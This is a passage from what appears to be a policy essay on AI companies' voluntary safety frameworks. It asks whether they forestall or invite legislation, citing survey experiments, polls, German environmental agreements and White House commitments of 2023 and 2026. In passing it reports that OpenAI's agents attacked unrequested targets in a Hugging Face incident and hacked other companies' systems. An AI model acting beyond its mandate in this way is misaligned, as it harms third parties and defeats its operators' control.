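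These dates do not fit the threat account very well. When Google DeepMind published its vaguer version in late September 2025, California's legislature had just passed Senate Bill 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The threat of state law was growing, so under the threat account promises should have become stronger. But a company that may soon be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to word it more cautiously, so an approaching law could weaken voluntary promises. Nobody has shown that this was Google DeepMind's reason.

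By 2025 all three leading developers had made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. Even before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, while asking the US government to regulate. Such clauses allow the other companies to follow if one lowers its standards, but they can also raise standards. Under its current policy, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

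### What Anthropic said about the lack of regulation

Anthropic's retreat of February 2026 seems at first to be the best evidence for the threat account. It came when Washington showed little interest in safety legislation. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

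But the executives were describing a different mechanism. In the threat account, a company restrains itself to avoid a law and relaxes when the law becomes unlikely. Anthropic complained that no law restrained its competitors, so its own restraint would achieve little. Under either mechanism, voluntary promises would weaken when legislation becomes less likely, but a company worried about unrestrained competitors would want the legislation to pass.

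This explanation warrants some scepticism, because a company that breaks a promise has an interest in blaming the government. Still, Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban on state laws when it could have stayed quiet, so its desire for some regulation seems to be more than an excuse.

### The evidence against the threat account

The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to Bengio and colleagues. At least seven companies therefore announced their first framework in a year that began with Trump revoking the main federal executive order on AI. If US companies wrote frameworks only to keep Congress from legislating, they would have had less reason to do so that year.

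Developers also took costly action that year, beyond publishing frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models that their tests could not rule out as helping someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that all three applied stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring as a precaution. The companies' frameworks called for measures like these, and the companies adopted them although Congress was not close to requiring them.

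In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic planned to wait at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No US law restricted the training run, and according to the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

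In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it paused in November. Anyone judging the company by its framework alone would have expected it not to, although an April revision had added that it might consider pausing even where none of its commitments required it.

No law restricted the run, but the threat of one had grown, so the delay is weaker evidence against the threat account than it appears. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models five months earlier, and voters had just elected a Congress that might be more eager to regulate AI. A company in that position might well want to look responsible.

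On the other hand, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) pairs the delay with a proposal for federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how quickly AI may improve itself. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that the company believes in these principles. A company that hoped to forestall a law would more likely argue that its voluntary steps made the law unnecessary. Anthropic's restraint could still be an attempt to shape a law that it expected anyway.

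Observers also disagree about how much restraint the delay involved. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the delay a step in the right direction but not far enough. In the same response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both views could be right, because six weeks may cost Anthropic a lot of business while its competitors, and its own smaller experiments, keep the field moving at nearly the same speed.

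### Other explanations

The deadline in the Seoul commitments explains the timing of the wave of frameworks in early 2025 much better than anything that was happening in Congress. The companies that signed the commitments had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of that month.

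The threat of law may still have influenced the companies. They made the promise in 2024, when Biden's order was in force, California was considering SB 1047, and the European Union was completing its AI Act. They may have promised under pressure and then kept their word after the pressure eased because breaking a dated public promise is embarrassing. But the prospect of embarrassment was evidently not enough for eight of the eventual 20 signatories, which missed the deadline and faced no legal consequences for doing so.

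European law is another possible explanation. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a framework. Any company that wanted to sell its most capable models in Europe had reason to prepare one, regardless of what Trump did. This would be early compliance with a law that had already passed, rather than self-regulation to prevent one. European law cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral AI, one of the eight Seoul signatories that failed to deliver, is French. It also does little to explain why, more than a year after the duties began, Anthropic delayed a training run.

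Staff have more influence over AI companies than over most employers, because good researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling on the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September and announced the delay in November, so the timing is consistent with staff pressure having influenced him. But the letter asked for government action, which also made a law more likely, so it doesn't help distinguish the effect of staff pressure from that of the threat of law.

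Amodei says that Anthropic uses recruitment to influence its competitors. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is his account of his own strategy, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. But if the strategy works, good practices can spread without any threat of legislation.

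Companies also face liability under ordinary law. Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue if the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a developer that ignored its own safety rules would have a weak defence. This could explain precautions taken when no bill was advancing. But the risk of being sued did not suddenly rise in February 2025 or fall in February 2026, so it explains little of the timing. Liability, like the fines in California, also gives companies a reason to write vague promises.

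The remaining explanation is that some developers believe what they say about the risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two developments of that summer as the main reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

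If developers act on a belief in the risk, they should become more careful when their models become more capable or when something goes wrong, whether or not a bill is advancing. The safeguards of 2025, the delay of 2026 and OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face incident all fit that pattern. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause does not, since its models were more capable in February 2026 than when it made the promise. Competition seems to have mattered more than belief in that decision.

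The evidence is perhaps easiest to reconcile if companies' promises and conduct have partly different causes. A company's willingness to make promises that hold regardless of what its rivals do seems to depend a good deal on whether it expects a law to bind those rivals too. Its handling of a particular model seems to depend more on what its tests find and how worried its leaders are. The evidence for this distinction comes mainly from Anthropic, which publishes more about its reasons than most developers do.

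### What a few companies over three years can show

The threat of law in the US has changed direction only a few times since 2023. The companies also read one another's frameworks, hire one another's staff and react to the same incidents, so their twelve frameworks provide far fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence. This evidence can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about its own comparison of six ways of governing AI, including voluntary commitments by developers.

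Though the cases are few, the safeguards of 2025 are enough to refute the claim that developers restrain themselves only when Congress is about to make them. They do not show how much less the companies would have done if nobody had ever threatened to regulate them. Public events also do not show how likely each company privately thought a law was, which is what the theory is about. In Ireland, the press ombudsman could testify about the publishers' motives, but the closest equivalent for AI is what chief executives write about themselves.

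The new Congress may provide a better test. In 2023 and 2026, both the threat of law and the apparent danger of the models increased, so developers had two reasons to be careful. A federal safety bill might advance in 2027 and then fail while models keep improving. Companies would then be expected to loosen their safeguards if they act mainly on the threat of law, but not if they act mainly on their own assessment of the danger.

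## Whether voluntary action lowers support for legislation

Whether developers' frameworks help to defeat a bill depends on how voters, campaigners and officials react to voluntary action. Evidence that developers loosened their safeguards after the bill failed would not settle this question. Researchers can test it with experiments in which they tell people that an industry has begun to regulate itself and see whether those people still want a law.

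There are three plausible predictions. Voluntary action may satisfy people, so that they stop asking for a law. Conservative MPs reacted roughly this way in 1995, when a new chairman of the Press Complaints Commission persuaded them to wait and see. It may instead increase support for a law by alerting people to a problem they had never thought about and showing them that a remedy is practical. Or people may dismiss it as insincere, in which case their support should stay the same, or rise if they feel the industry is trying to manipulate them.

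All three reactions can occur at once. If satisfaction lowers average support by 12 points and alarm raises it by 5, a survey would show a net fall of 7 points.

### Breadth and depth in environmental programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran the most thorough test in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). It covered six environmental issues, including wind turbines and plastic food and drink packaging. They surveyed three groups that might demand a law: the public, government officials, and people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. Respondents rated their support for government regulation on a 100-point scale, read about a voluntary programme by the companies concerned, and then rated their support again.

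The researchers randomly varied the programme's breadth and depth. Either the whole industry or only half of it took part, and the companies agreed to do either a lot (a deep programme) or rather little (a shallow one). Because each person read a randomly chosen version, differences in their reactions can't be due to the kind of people who read each version.

When the whole industry took part, support for regulation fell in all three groups.

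| Group | Support before | Fall after a deep programme | Fall after a shallow programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 20 | 14 |
| Public | 50 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Officials | 39 | 11 | 9 |

These figures are average ratings, not percentages of people in favour. The public's support fell by about a fifth. Support among Audubon affiliates fell the most, but it had started so high that even a deep programme left it at 49, about where the public's had started.

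When only half the industry took part, support for legislation barely changed, and in the case of wind turbines it sometimes rose. A partial programme may show that a change is practical and draw attention to the companies that refuse to make it.

People who read about a programme covering half the industry hardly changed their answers when asked the same question again. This is some evidence that the larger changes in response to fuller programmes did not arise just because people thought the researchers expected them to change their answers.

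Shallow programmes lowered support for legislation almost as much as deep ones, which makes forestalling a law much cheaper. Suppose a deep programme costs an industry 40 and a shallow one costs 10. Among officials, the shallow programme lowers support for a law by 9 points and the deep one by 11, so spending the extra 30 lowers support by only 2 more points. An industry that cares only about avoiding a law will choose the shallow programme.

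This weakens the economic argument that forestalling a law benefits the public as well as the industry, because that argument assumes people can judge what voluntary restraint is worth. In the earlier illustration, a campaign for a law worth 100 cost 30 and had an even chance of success, so the public would drop it only for restraint worth at least 40. If people instead drop it for restraint worth 10, they forgo an average of 25 (half of 100, plus half of 10, less 30), and the industry has forestalled the law while leaving the public worse off.

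Audubon affiliates responded more to a deep programme than to a shallow one, perhaps because people who follow environmental policy are better at recognising a token measure. Even in this group, a shallow programme had 70% of the effect of a deep one.

The experiment measured opinions soon after people read a simple description of a programme. In a real campaign, opponents would attack the programme's weaknesses, and reporters might discover that companies were ignoring it. The officials were also a pilot sample for CivicPulse, which surveys local government, so few were likely to vote on a national law. Legislators also do not always follow public opinion. Several British governments gave up on press laws because they feared newspapers, even when people were angry with the press.

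### When corporate action raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that companies' announcements of voluntary action can increase public support for legislation, but that the effect depends on a person's political orientation. Their two studies examined how people react when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or selling cage-free eggs. The news might make people want a law less because companies seemed to be handling the problem, or more because it made them see that the issue needed regulation.

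An average can hide a split of this kind. If support rises by 8 points among half the public and falls by 8 points among the other half, the average stays the same, but a politician who depends on either half would notice the change.

The researchers asked about different laws, which probably explains much of the disagreement between their studies. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practices companies had already adopted. A supermarket that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that farmers can supply them, and it may gain if a law makes its competitors do the same. Dana and Nadler cite a theory that some firms adopt costly measures in order to bring about tougher rules and raise their rivals' costs. Malhotra and colleagues were interested in regulation stricter than the voluntary programme. Modest voluntary action may persuade people that stricter rules are unnecessary,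 but it gives them no obvious reason to oppose a law requiring what the industry already does.

The before-and-after design also made it less likely that news of a voluntary programme would alarm people. Someone who has just rated a ban on plastic packaging already knows that others consider packaging a problem, so the news can still satisfy them but can hardly alert them. Outside a survey, many people first hear about a problem when a company announces that it is dealing with it. The falls in support that Malhotra and colleagues measured may therefore be larger than the effect on people who had never considered the issue.

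Finally, how much of an industry acts may matter here too. Dana and Nadler's main examples of companies that changed their practices under activist pressure are McDonald's and Walmart. Even companies that large are only part of their industries, and in the other experiment partial programmes did little to reduce support for legislation.

For AI, this suggests that a safety framework could affect support for two bills differently. A law requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it resembles the laws Dana and Nadler studied, and existing frameworks might make it more popular. A law that required a licence for each new model, or limited how fast companies could train more capable ones, would go well beyond what most developers do voluntarily. Frameworks seem more likely to reduce support for such a law.

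### What people say about AI regulation

On July 24, 2023, days after the first seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 American adults and named no outside sponsor. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 71% wanted Congress to turn the commitments into legal requirements. While 48% trusted tech companies to uphold their commitment to responsible development, 42% did not. Only 32% had heard about the White House agreement, so it could not already have satisfied most respondents.

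Recent users of AI chat programs were better informed (63% knew about the agreement) and more trusting (67%), yet 80% of them wanted a law. This doesn't fit the prediction that voluntary action satisfies people, but there were only about 150 of these users, and they differed from other respondents in education and probably in many other ways. The law would also have required only what the companies had just promised.

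Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best international evidence. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

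People slightly preferred governments to technology firms as developers of the rules. A proposal was 2.9 percentage points less likely to be chosen if technology firms would develop the rules, whereas it was 12.5 points more likely to be chosen if the aim was safety. The preference for governments was strongest in China (10.5 points), followed by Germany (5.7), the UK (5.2) and the US (2.8). Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference.

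These results are somewhat encouraging for a company that hopes to forestall a law. On the American estimates, people would choose safety rules developed by technology firms over a typical alternative about 57% of the time, compared with about 43% for national rules developed by the government to promote innovation. Americans seem to care much more about the purpose of rules than about who writes them, so a voluntary framework that people believe is about safety might be fairly popular.

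The preference for government was also about four points stronger when a topic came second than when it came first, which implies it was less than one point at the start of the exercise. Many people may not have a firm view until they have thought about the question. But people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs are more likely to influence legislation, and their preference for government was nearly nine points stronger than that of people with none of these.

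Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents compared kinds of regulation, and the proposals did not specify whether anyone would enforce the rules. The three topics also leave out the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address, such as AI help with making biological weapons.

American polls in 2026 offered a starker choice and found much larger majorities for law. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, designed and ran a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, published as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Among voters under 35, 50% chose required review. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join. It also paired most options with an objection, so the exact figures depend partly on its wording.

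Polls with other sponsors found similar majorities. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey by the Harris Poll and HarrisX for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new government regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. But in its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

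Some evidence also supports the prediction that people will see voluntary action as insincere. In June, the polling company Verasight funded and ran a survey of 1,690 adults. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were not sure. However, the question was about proposed rules, and people may be less critical of a safeguard that a company has already paid for.

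### Why the polls do not settle the question

None of these polls shows whether voluntary frameworks reduce support for a law. Someone can prefer required review to voluntary review and still care less about getting it because companies already do some testing. For example, support for required review might be 65% today but 80% if no company had a framework. The frameworks would then have lowered support by 15 percentage points, even though a poll taken today would still show a large majority in favor of the law.

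In the AI Policy Institute's questions about data centers, voters' support for a local ban depended on the alternative. When the only other option was a local data center with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the other option was a data center with mandatory safety guardrails, support for the same ban fell 19 points to 38%. Offering a milder measure thus reduced support for a stricter one, but the milder measure was compulsory, so the result does not show that a company's promise would have had the same effect.

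Trends over time have a similar problem. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation had risen by six points since December 2025, after a year in which the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled. Models also became more capable over that period and there were alarming incidents, so the rise is not good evidence that frameworks fail to satisfy the public. If those developments raised support by 16 points and the frameworks lowered it by 10, pollsters would find the same rise of six.

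The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned a survey in February and March 2026 and repeated it in June and July. The same 1,241 people answered both times, so a change in their answers cannot come from reaching a different sample. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could easily be chance. Over the same months, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, so opinions on AI could clearly change. The center did not ask whether people had heard of any company's safeguards.

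Another approach is to test whether people who trust AI companies support regulation less. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no relationship between trust in technology companies and general support for regulating AI. People with high trust preferred government rules over company rules less strongly, though they still leaned slightly towards government. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the relationship between trust in the industry and support for regulation depended on whether the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was.

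If frameworks reduce the demand for law mainly by making companies look trustworthy, these weak relationships suggest that the effect is small. But the relationships come from comparing different people at one time. Someone who has always trusted technology companies may differ in many ways from someone who begins to trust one after reading about its safety tests.

### The experiment that is missing

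No published experiment seems to have tested whether learning about AI companies' safety frameworks changes people's support for a law. The closest work is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which describes two experiments in which some people read about deceptive uses of AI by political campaigns. Those people became more supportive of stricter oversight, and even of stopping AI development altogether. A single piece of information can therefore change opinions on AI regulation, though a reassuring message about a safety framework might have a weaker effect than alarming news about AI.

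A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to six groups. One would read nothing, and another would read only about the dangers of advanced AI. The other four would read about the dangers and then about a voluntary framework, which would be either deep or shallow and adopted by either all leading developers or only half of them. A deep framework might include a promise to stop development if a model crossed a threshold, while a shallow one might include only a promise to test models and publish the results.

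Comparing the first two groups would show how much the dangers alone alarm people, and comparing the second group with the other four would show whether a framework reassures them. Nobody would rate the law beforehand, because that would alert the group meant to read nothing. Everyone who read about a framework would also say whether they expected companies to keep to it. Their answers would help separate people who didn't believe the promise from people who believed it but still wanted a law.

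Such an experiment would be manageable in size. Malhotra and colleagues found effects of about 10 points among the public, but people may trust AI companies less, so the experiment should be able to detect an effect of 5 points. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, each group needs about 565 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Six groups would need about 3,400 people, far fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

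The experiment should ask about at least two laws, one that would make the framework compulsory and one that would go much further. If Dana and Nadler's result applies to AI, reading about a framework might raise support for the first law among at least some voters while lowering support for the second. Researchers should also question people again some weeks later, and in the meantime tell some of them how well companies kept earlier promises. Wang and colleagues found that companies could document only about half of what they had promised the White House.

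Campaigners and legislative staff would be worth including as well as voters. People who work on AI safety know the frameworks in detail, and some considered such commitments worthless after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A member of Congress who has seen only a summary may be easier to satisfy.

### Whether AI commitments count as broad

In the environmental experiment, voluntary action had a large effect on support for legislation when participation was broad, and almost none otherwise. Whether participation in AI commitments is broad depends on which companies one counts. Little more than half of the Seoul signatories had published the framework they promised, and some capable Chinese developers had never promised one, but nearly all the leading American developers had a framework by the end of 2025.

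Voters who do not know which developers are missing from a joint pledge, such as the one that companies made at the White House in 2026, may mistake it for a promise by the whole industry. Companies that want to forestall a law therefore have a reason to recruit well-known signatories, even if obscure companies build models that are nearly as dangerous.

The frameworks are much easier to classify by depth, and most are shallow, judging by the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave them. If the public reacts to AI as it did to packaging and wind turbines, this shallowness would do little to weaken the frameworks' effect on support for legislation, as long as the whole industry seemed to have joined. The companies would then gain more politically from persuading the last few developers to sign than from strengthening their own safeguards.

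The share of companies taking part also matters more for reducing the risk from AI than for reducing plastic packaging. If half of an industry's equally large manufacturers halve their use of plastic, the total falls by a quarter, but if half of all AI developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, an attacker can still use a model from the other half. People who understand this have a good reason to keep asking for a law as long as one capable developer stays out. Others may think that nine developers out of ten is enough. Malhotra and colleagues tested only participation by half and by all of the companies, so their results cannot show how many companies must stay out before a programme stops reassuring people.

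Foreign developers add a further difficulty. Congress can restrict the use of DeepSeek's models in the United States, but it cannot control how the company trains them in China. Some voters may conclude that an American law would be pointless, or would only hold back American companies. If foreign developers refused to join a voluntary effort, support for a national law could therefore be weak even if the effort had satisfied no one. These voters might prefer an international agreement, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international rules.

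## Agreements that governments accept in place of law

Voluntary action that satisfies the officials who would otherwise propose a law can forestall it, even if no voter's mind changes. In a negotiated agreement, companies promise to behave in a certain way and the government, openly or not, holds back a law. Ireland made such an agreement with its newspaper publishers.

Germany made dozens of such agreements on environmental policy. *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Protection* (Rennings, Brockmann and Bergmann, 1997) describes them as barter, in which the environment minister presents a draft ordinance and industry responds with "voluntary" concessions. The paper borrows a comparison between the minister's tactic and that of torturers, who began by showing victims their instruments.

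The government usually lowers its demands to reach an agreement. In every case that Rennings and colleagues studied, the final agreement was less strict than what the government had first announced. Companies offer only what suits their interests, and trade associations tend to bargain harder than individual members would. Consumers and campaigners have little influence because they do not take part in the negotiations.

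The promises are also unenforceable. A company that breaks one pays no fine, and a government that sued over it would lose. Companies have no guarantee of avoiding the law either, since a later government can still pass it.

### How to tell whether a government held back a law

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate what they gave up. A minister may present as a hard bargain something that companies were going to do anyway, and an industry may claim to have averted a law that nobody was planning. Three kinds of evidence would show that a government really held one back:

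1. A live proposal: officials or legislators with the power to act were considering a specific measure before the agreement.
2. A stated exchange: at least one side said that the promises depended on the government's restraint.
3. A withdrawal: the government then dropped or postponed the measure.

The two sides may have made a private deal, so the absence of a stated exchange proves little. It matters more if no proposal for a law was under consideration, although a government might also agree not to start work on one. Even all three together would not show that the law would have passed without the agreement.

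### The German declaration on global warming

In the early 1990s the German government aimed to cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions by 25% by 2005. It began discussing an agreement with industry in 1990, but the talks soon slowed. According to the European Environment Agency's *Germany*, in December 1994, as a UN climate conference in Berlin approached, the government threatened industry with an ordinance on waste heat and a tax on carbon and energy. In March 1995, 15 trade associations published a declaration promising to cut emissions per unit of output by up to 20% from their 1987 level by 2005.

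This case has all three kinds of evidence. The threats were specific and recent. Companies joined mainly to keep either measure from taking effect, and individual associations made their promises conditional on this. Some had feared getting the tax as well as the agreement. The government then introduced neither measure, though there was still some discussion of imposing them on companies that failed to do their share.

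The government got fairly little in return. A 20% cut in emissions per unit leaves total emissions unchanged if output grows by 25%. *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection* (Kübler, 1998) also found that by 1995 industry had already achieved most of what its revised 1996 declaration promised for 2005.

The cement industry's figures, which the European Environment Agency reproduces, show how this could happen. Cement makers used 3,510 kilojoules of energy per kilogram in 1987 and promised to cut this to 2,800 by 2005. By 1995 they had cut it to 3,000, achieving about 70% of the promised reduction. Energy use per kilogram had fallen by 25% in the former East Germany but by only 6% in the west. Much of the progress therefore came from closing or modernising old eastern factories after reunification. Some companies may have cut their energy use early because they expected the tax,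 but reunification would have produced large savings without any threat.

Research institutes and environmental groups criticised the declaration, and in 1996 industry published a stronger one that dropped the words "up to" and measured the overall target from 1990. Industry also appointed an economic research institute to check the results, and four more associations joined. The threat of a tax still seems to have worried industry. In November 1995 the German industry federation and its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren (1995), issued a joint statement arguing that an energy tax would raise production costs far out of proportion to its ecological benefits.

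Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements led several developed countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes. In Germany the suspension was temporary. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election and began an ecological tax reform the next year. Kohlhaas (2011) explains that the coalition tried to avoid sharp cost increases in any one industry. The German agreement delayed a tax by about four years at most, and perhaps not at all, because the earlier government might have failed to pass one.

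Bargaining continued despite the new tax. In November 2000 industry promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 28% from 1990 levels by 2005. In return, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, the government agreed to postpone further regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the tax. A negotiated agreement can therefore exist alongside a law, and companies may bargain over the details of a law they failed to prevent.

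Drawing on Germany's experience, Rennings and colleagues warned that if a government announces that it prefers agreements to law on principle, industry has less reason to offer much, and the government has fewer options if the agreement fails.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* lists eight. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also agreed to reward people who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do.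 Finally, they agreed to research AI's risks to society and to use AI to address major social problems.

The commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not apply to models the companies had already released. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out a more serious gap, which is that the companies promised to test their models but not to base release decisions on the results. A company could find a danger, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

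Officials presented the commitments as a step towards law. President Biden said on the day of the announcement that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, regulations and oversight. The White House added that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies agreed that their commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

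There was thus no stated exchange. The government withdrew nothing, and it issued its executive order three months later. It had little to withdraw, since Morrison Foerster described legislators as still gathering information and not close to passing a national AI law.

The commitments might still have reduced the pressure on Congress. Morrison Foerster thought legislators could become "less inclined to rush legislation" if companies were acting on their own, and Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the commitments would help or block regulation. Congress passed no AI safety law in the following years, but this is weak evidence that the commitments blocked one, because Congress had also spent years debating a general privacy law without passing it.

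The government at least obtained promises that outsiders could check later, even if companies' record of keeping them was mixed.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next White House agreement followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Several executives were calling for slower development. On September 29, 2026, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six of them. Trump published it as an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

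webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
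2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

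The outside audit is the most promising part, but its value depends on the controls it examines. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A company that planned to test its models for hacking ability once a year, and did so carefully, could pass the audit even if its models became dangerous within a month of each test. None of the four points sets a capability threshold, requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, or makes it stop development if the audit goes badly.

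The agreement also changes more for some companies than for others. Anthropic already had outside checks on its procedures, but xAI had dropped its commitment to outside testing, so an audit could be a real change for xAI.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. All six companies had already published safety frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft, which also had frameworks and had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

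Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The European Environment Agency used almost the same words for the German declaration, which it also described as a gentlemen's agreement with no legal basis. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the AI agreement. A company that breaks it risks criticism from the president, the public and the other signatories, but the agreement itself sets no penalty.

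Ordinary law might fill some of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised an independent audit and never held one. But Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the commission. OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack of Hugging Face, and that lawsuit does not depend on the agreement.

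### What the administration said about legislation

The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they would carry out the controls whether or not a law required them. They set no date for legislation and named no event that would trigger it.

The administration showed little interest in using that opening. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said technology had overtaken the proposals in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The one law Trump asked Congress for that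 day concerned the official use of the term "super intelligence".

The people involved disagreed about whether the agreement was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Signing evidently did not commit a company to oppose legislation, since Amodei proposed a federal law two months later.

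The three kinds of evidence indicate that the Joint Commitment did not prevent a law. The administration had no bill to withdraw, and neither side said the promises were made to avoid one. The two sides may have bargained privately over something other than legislation. After Anthropic was ordered to withdraw two models in June, developers had reason to want good relations with the government. They may have hoped that a public promise would make another such order less likely, but neither side has confirmed this.

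The administration also made plans beyond the agreement. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and on October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead the force, which would include the vice president and the treasury secretary. These plans would give officials more responsibility for AI without giving companies new legal duties.

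### The case for the agreement and the case for law

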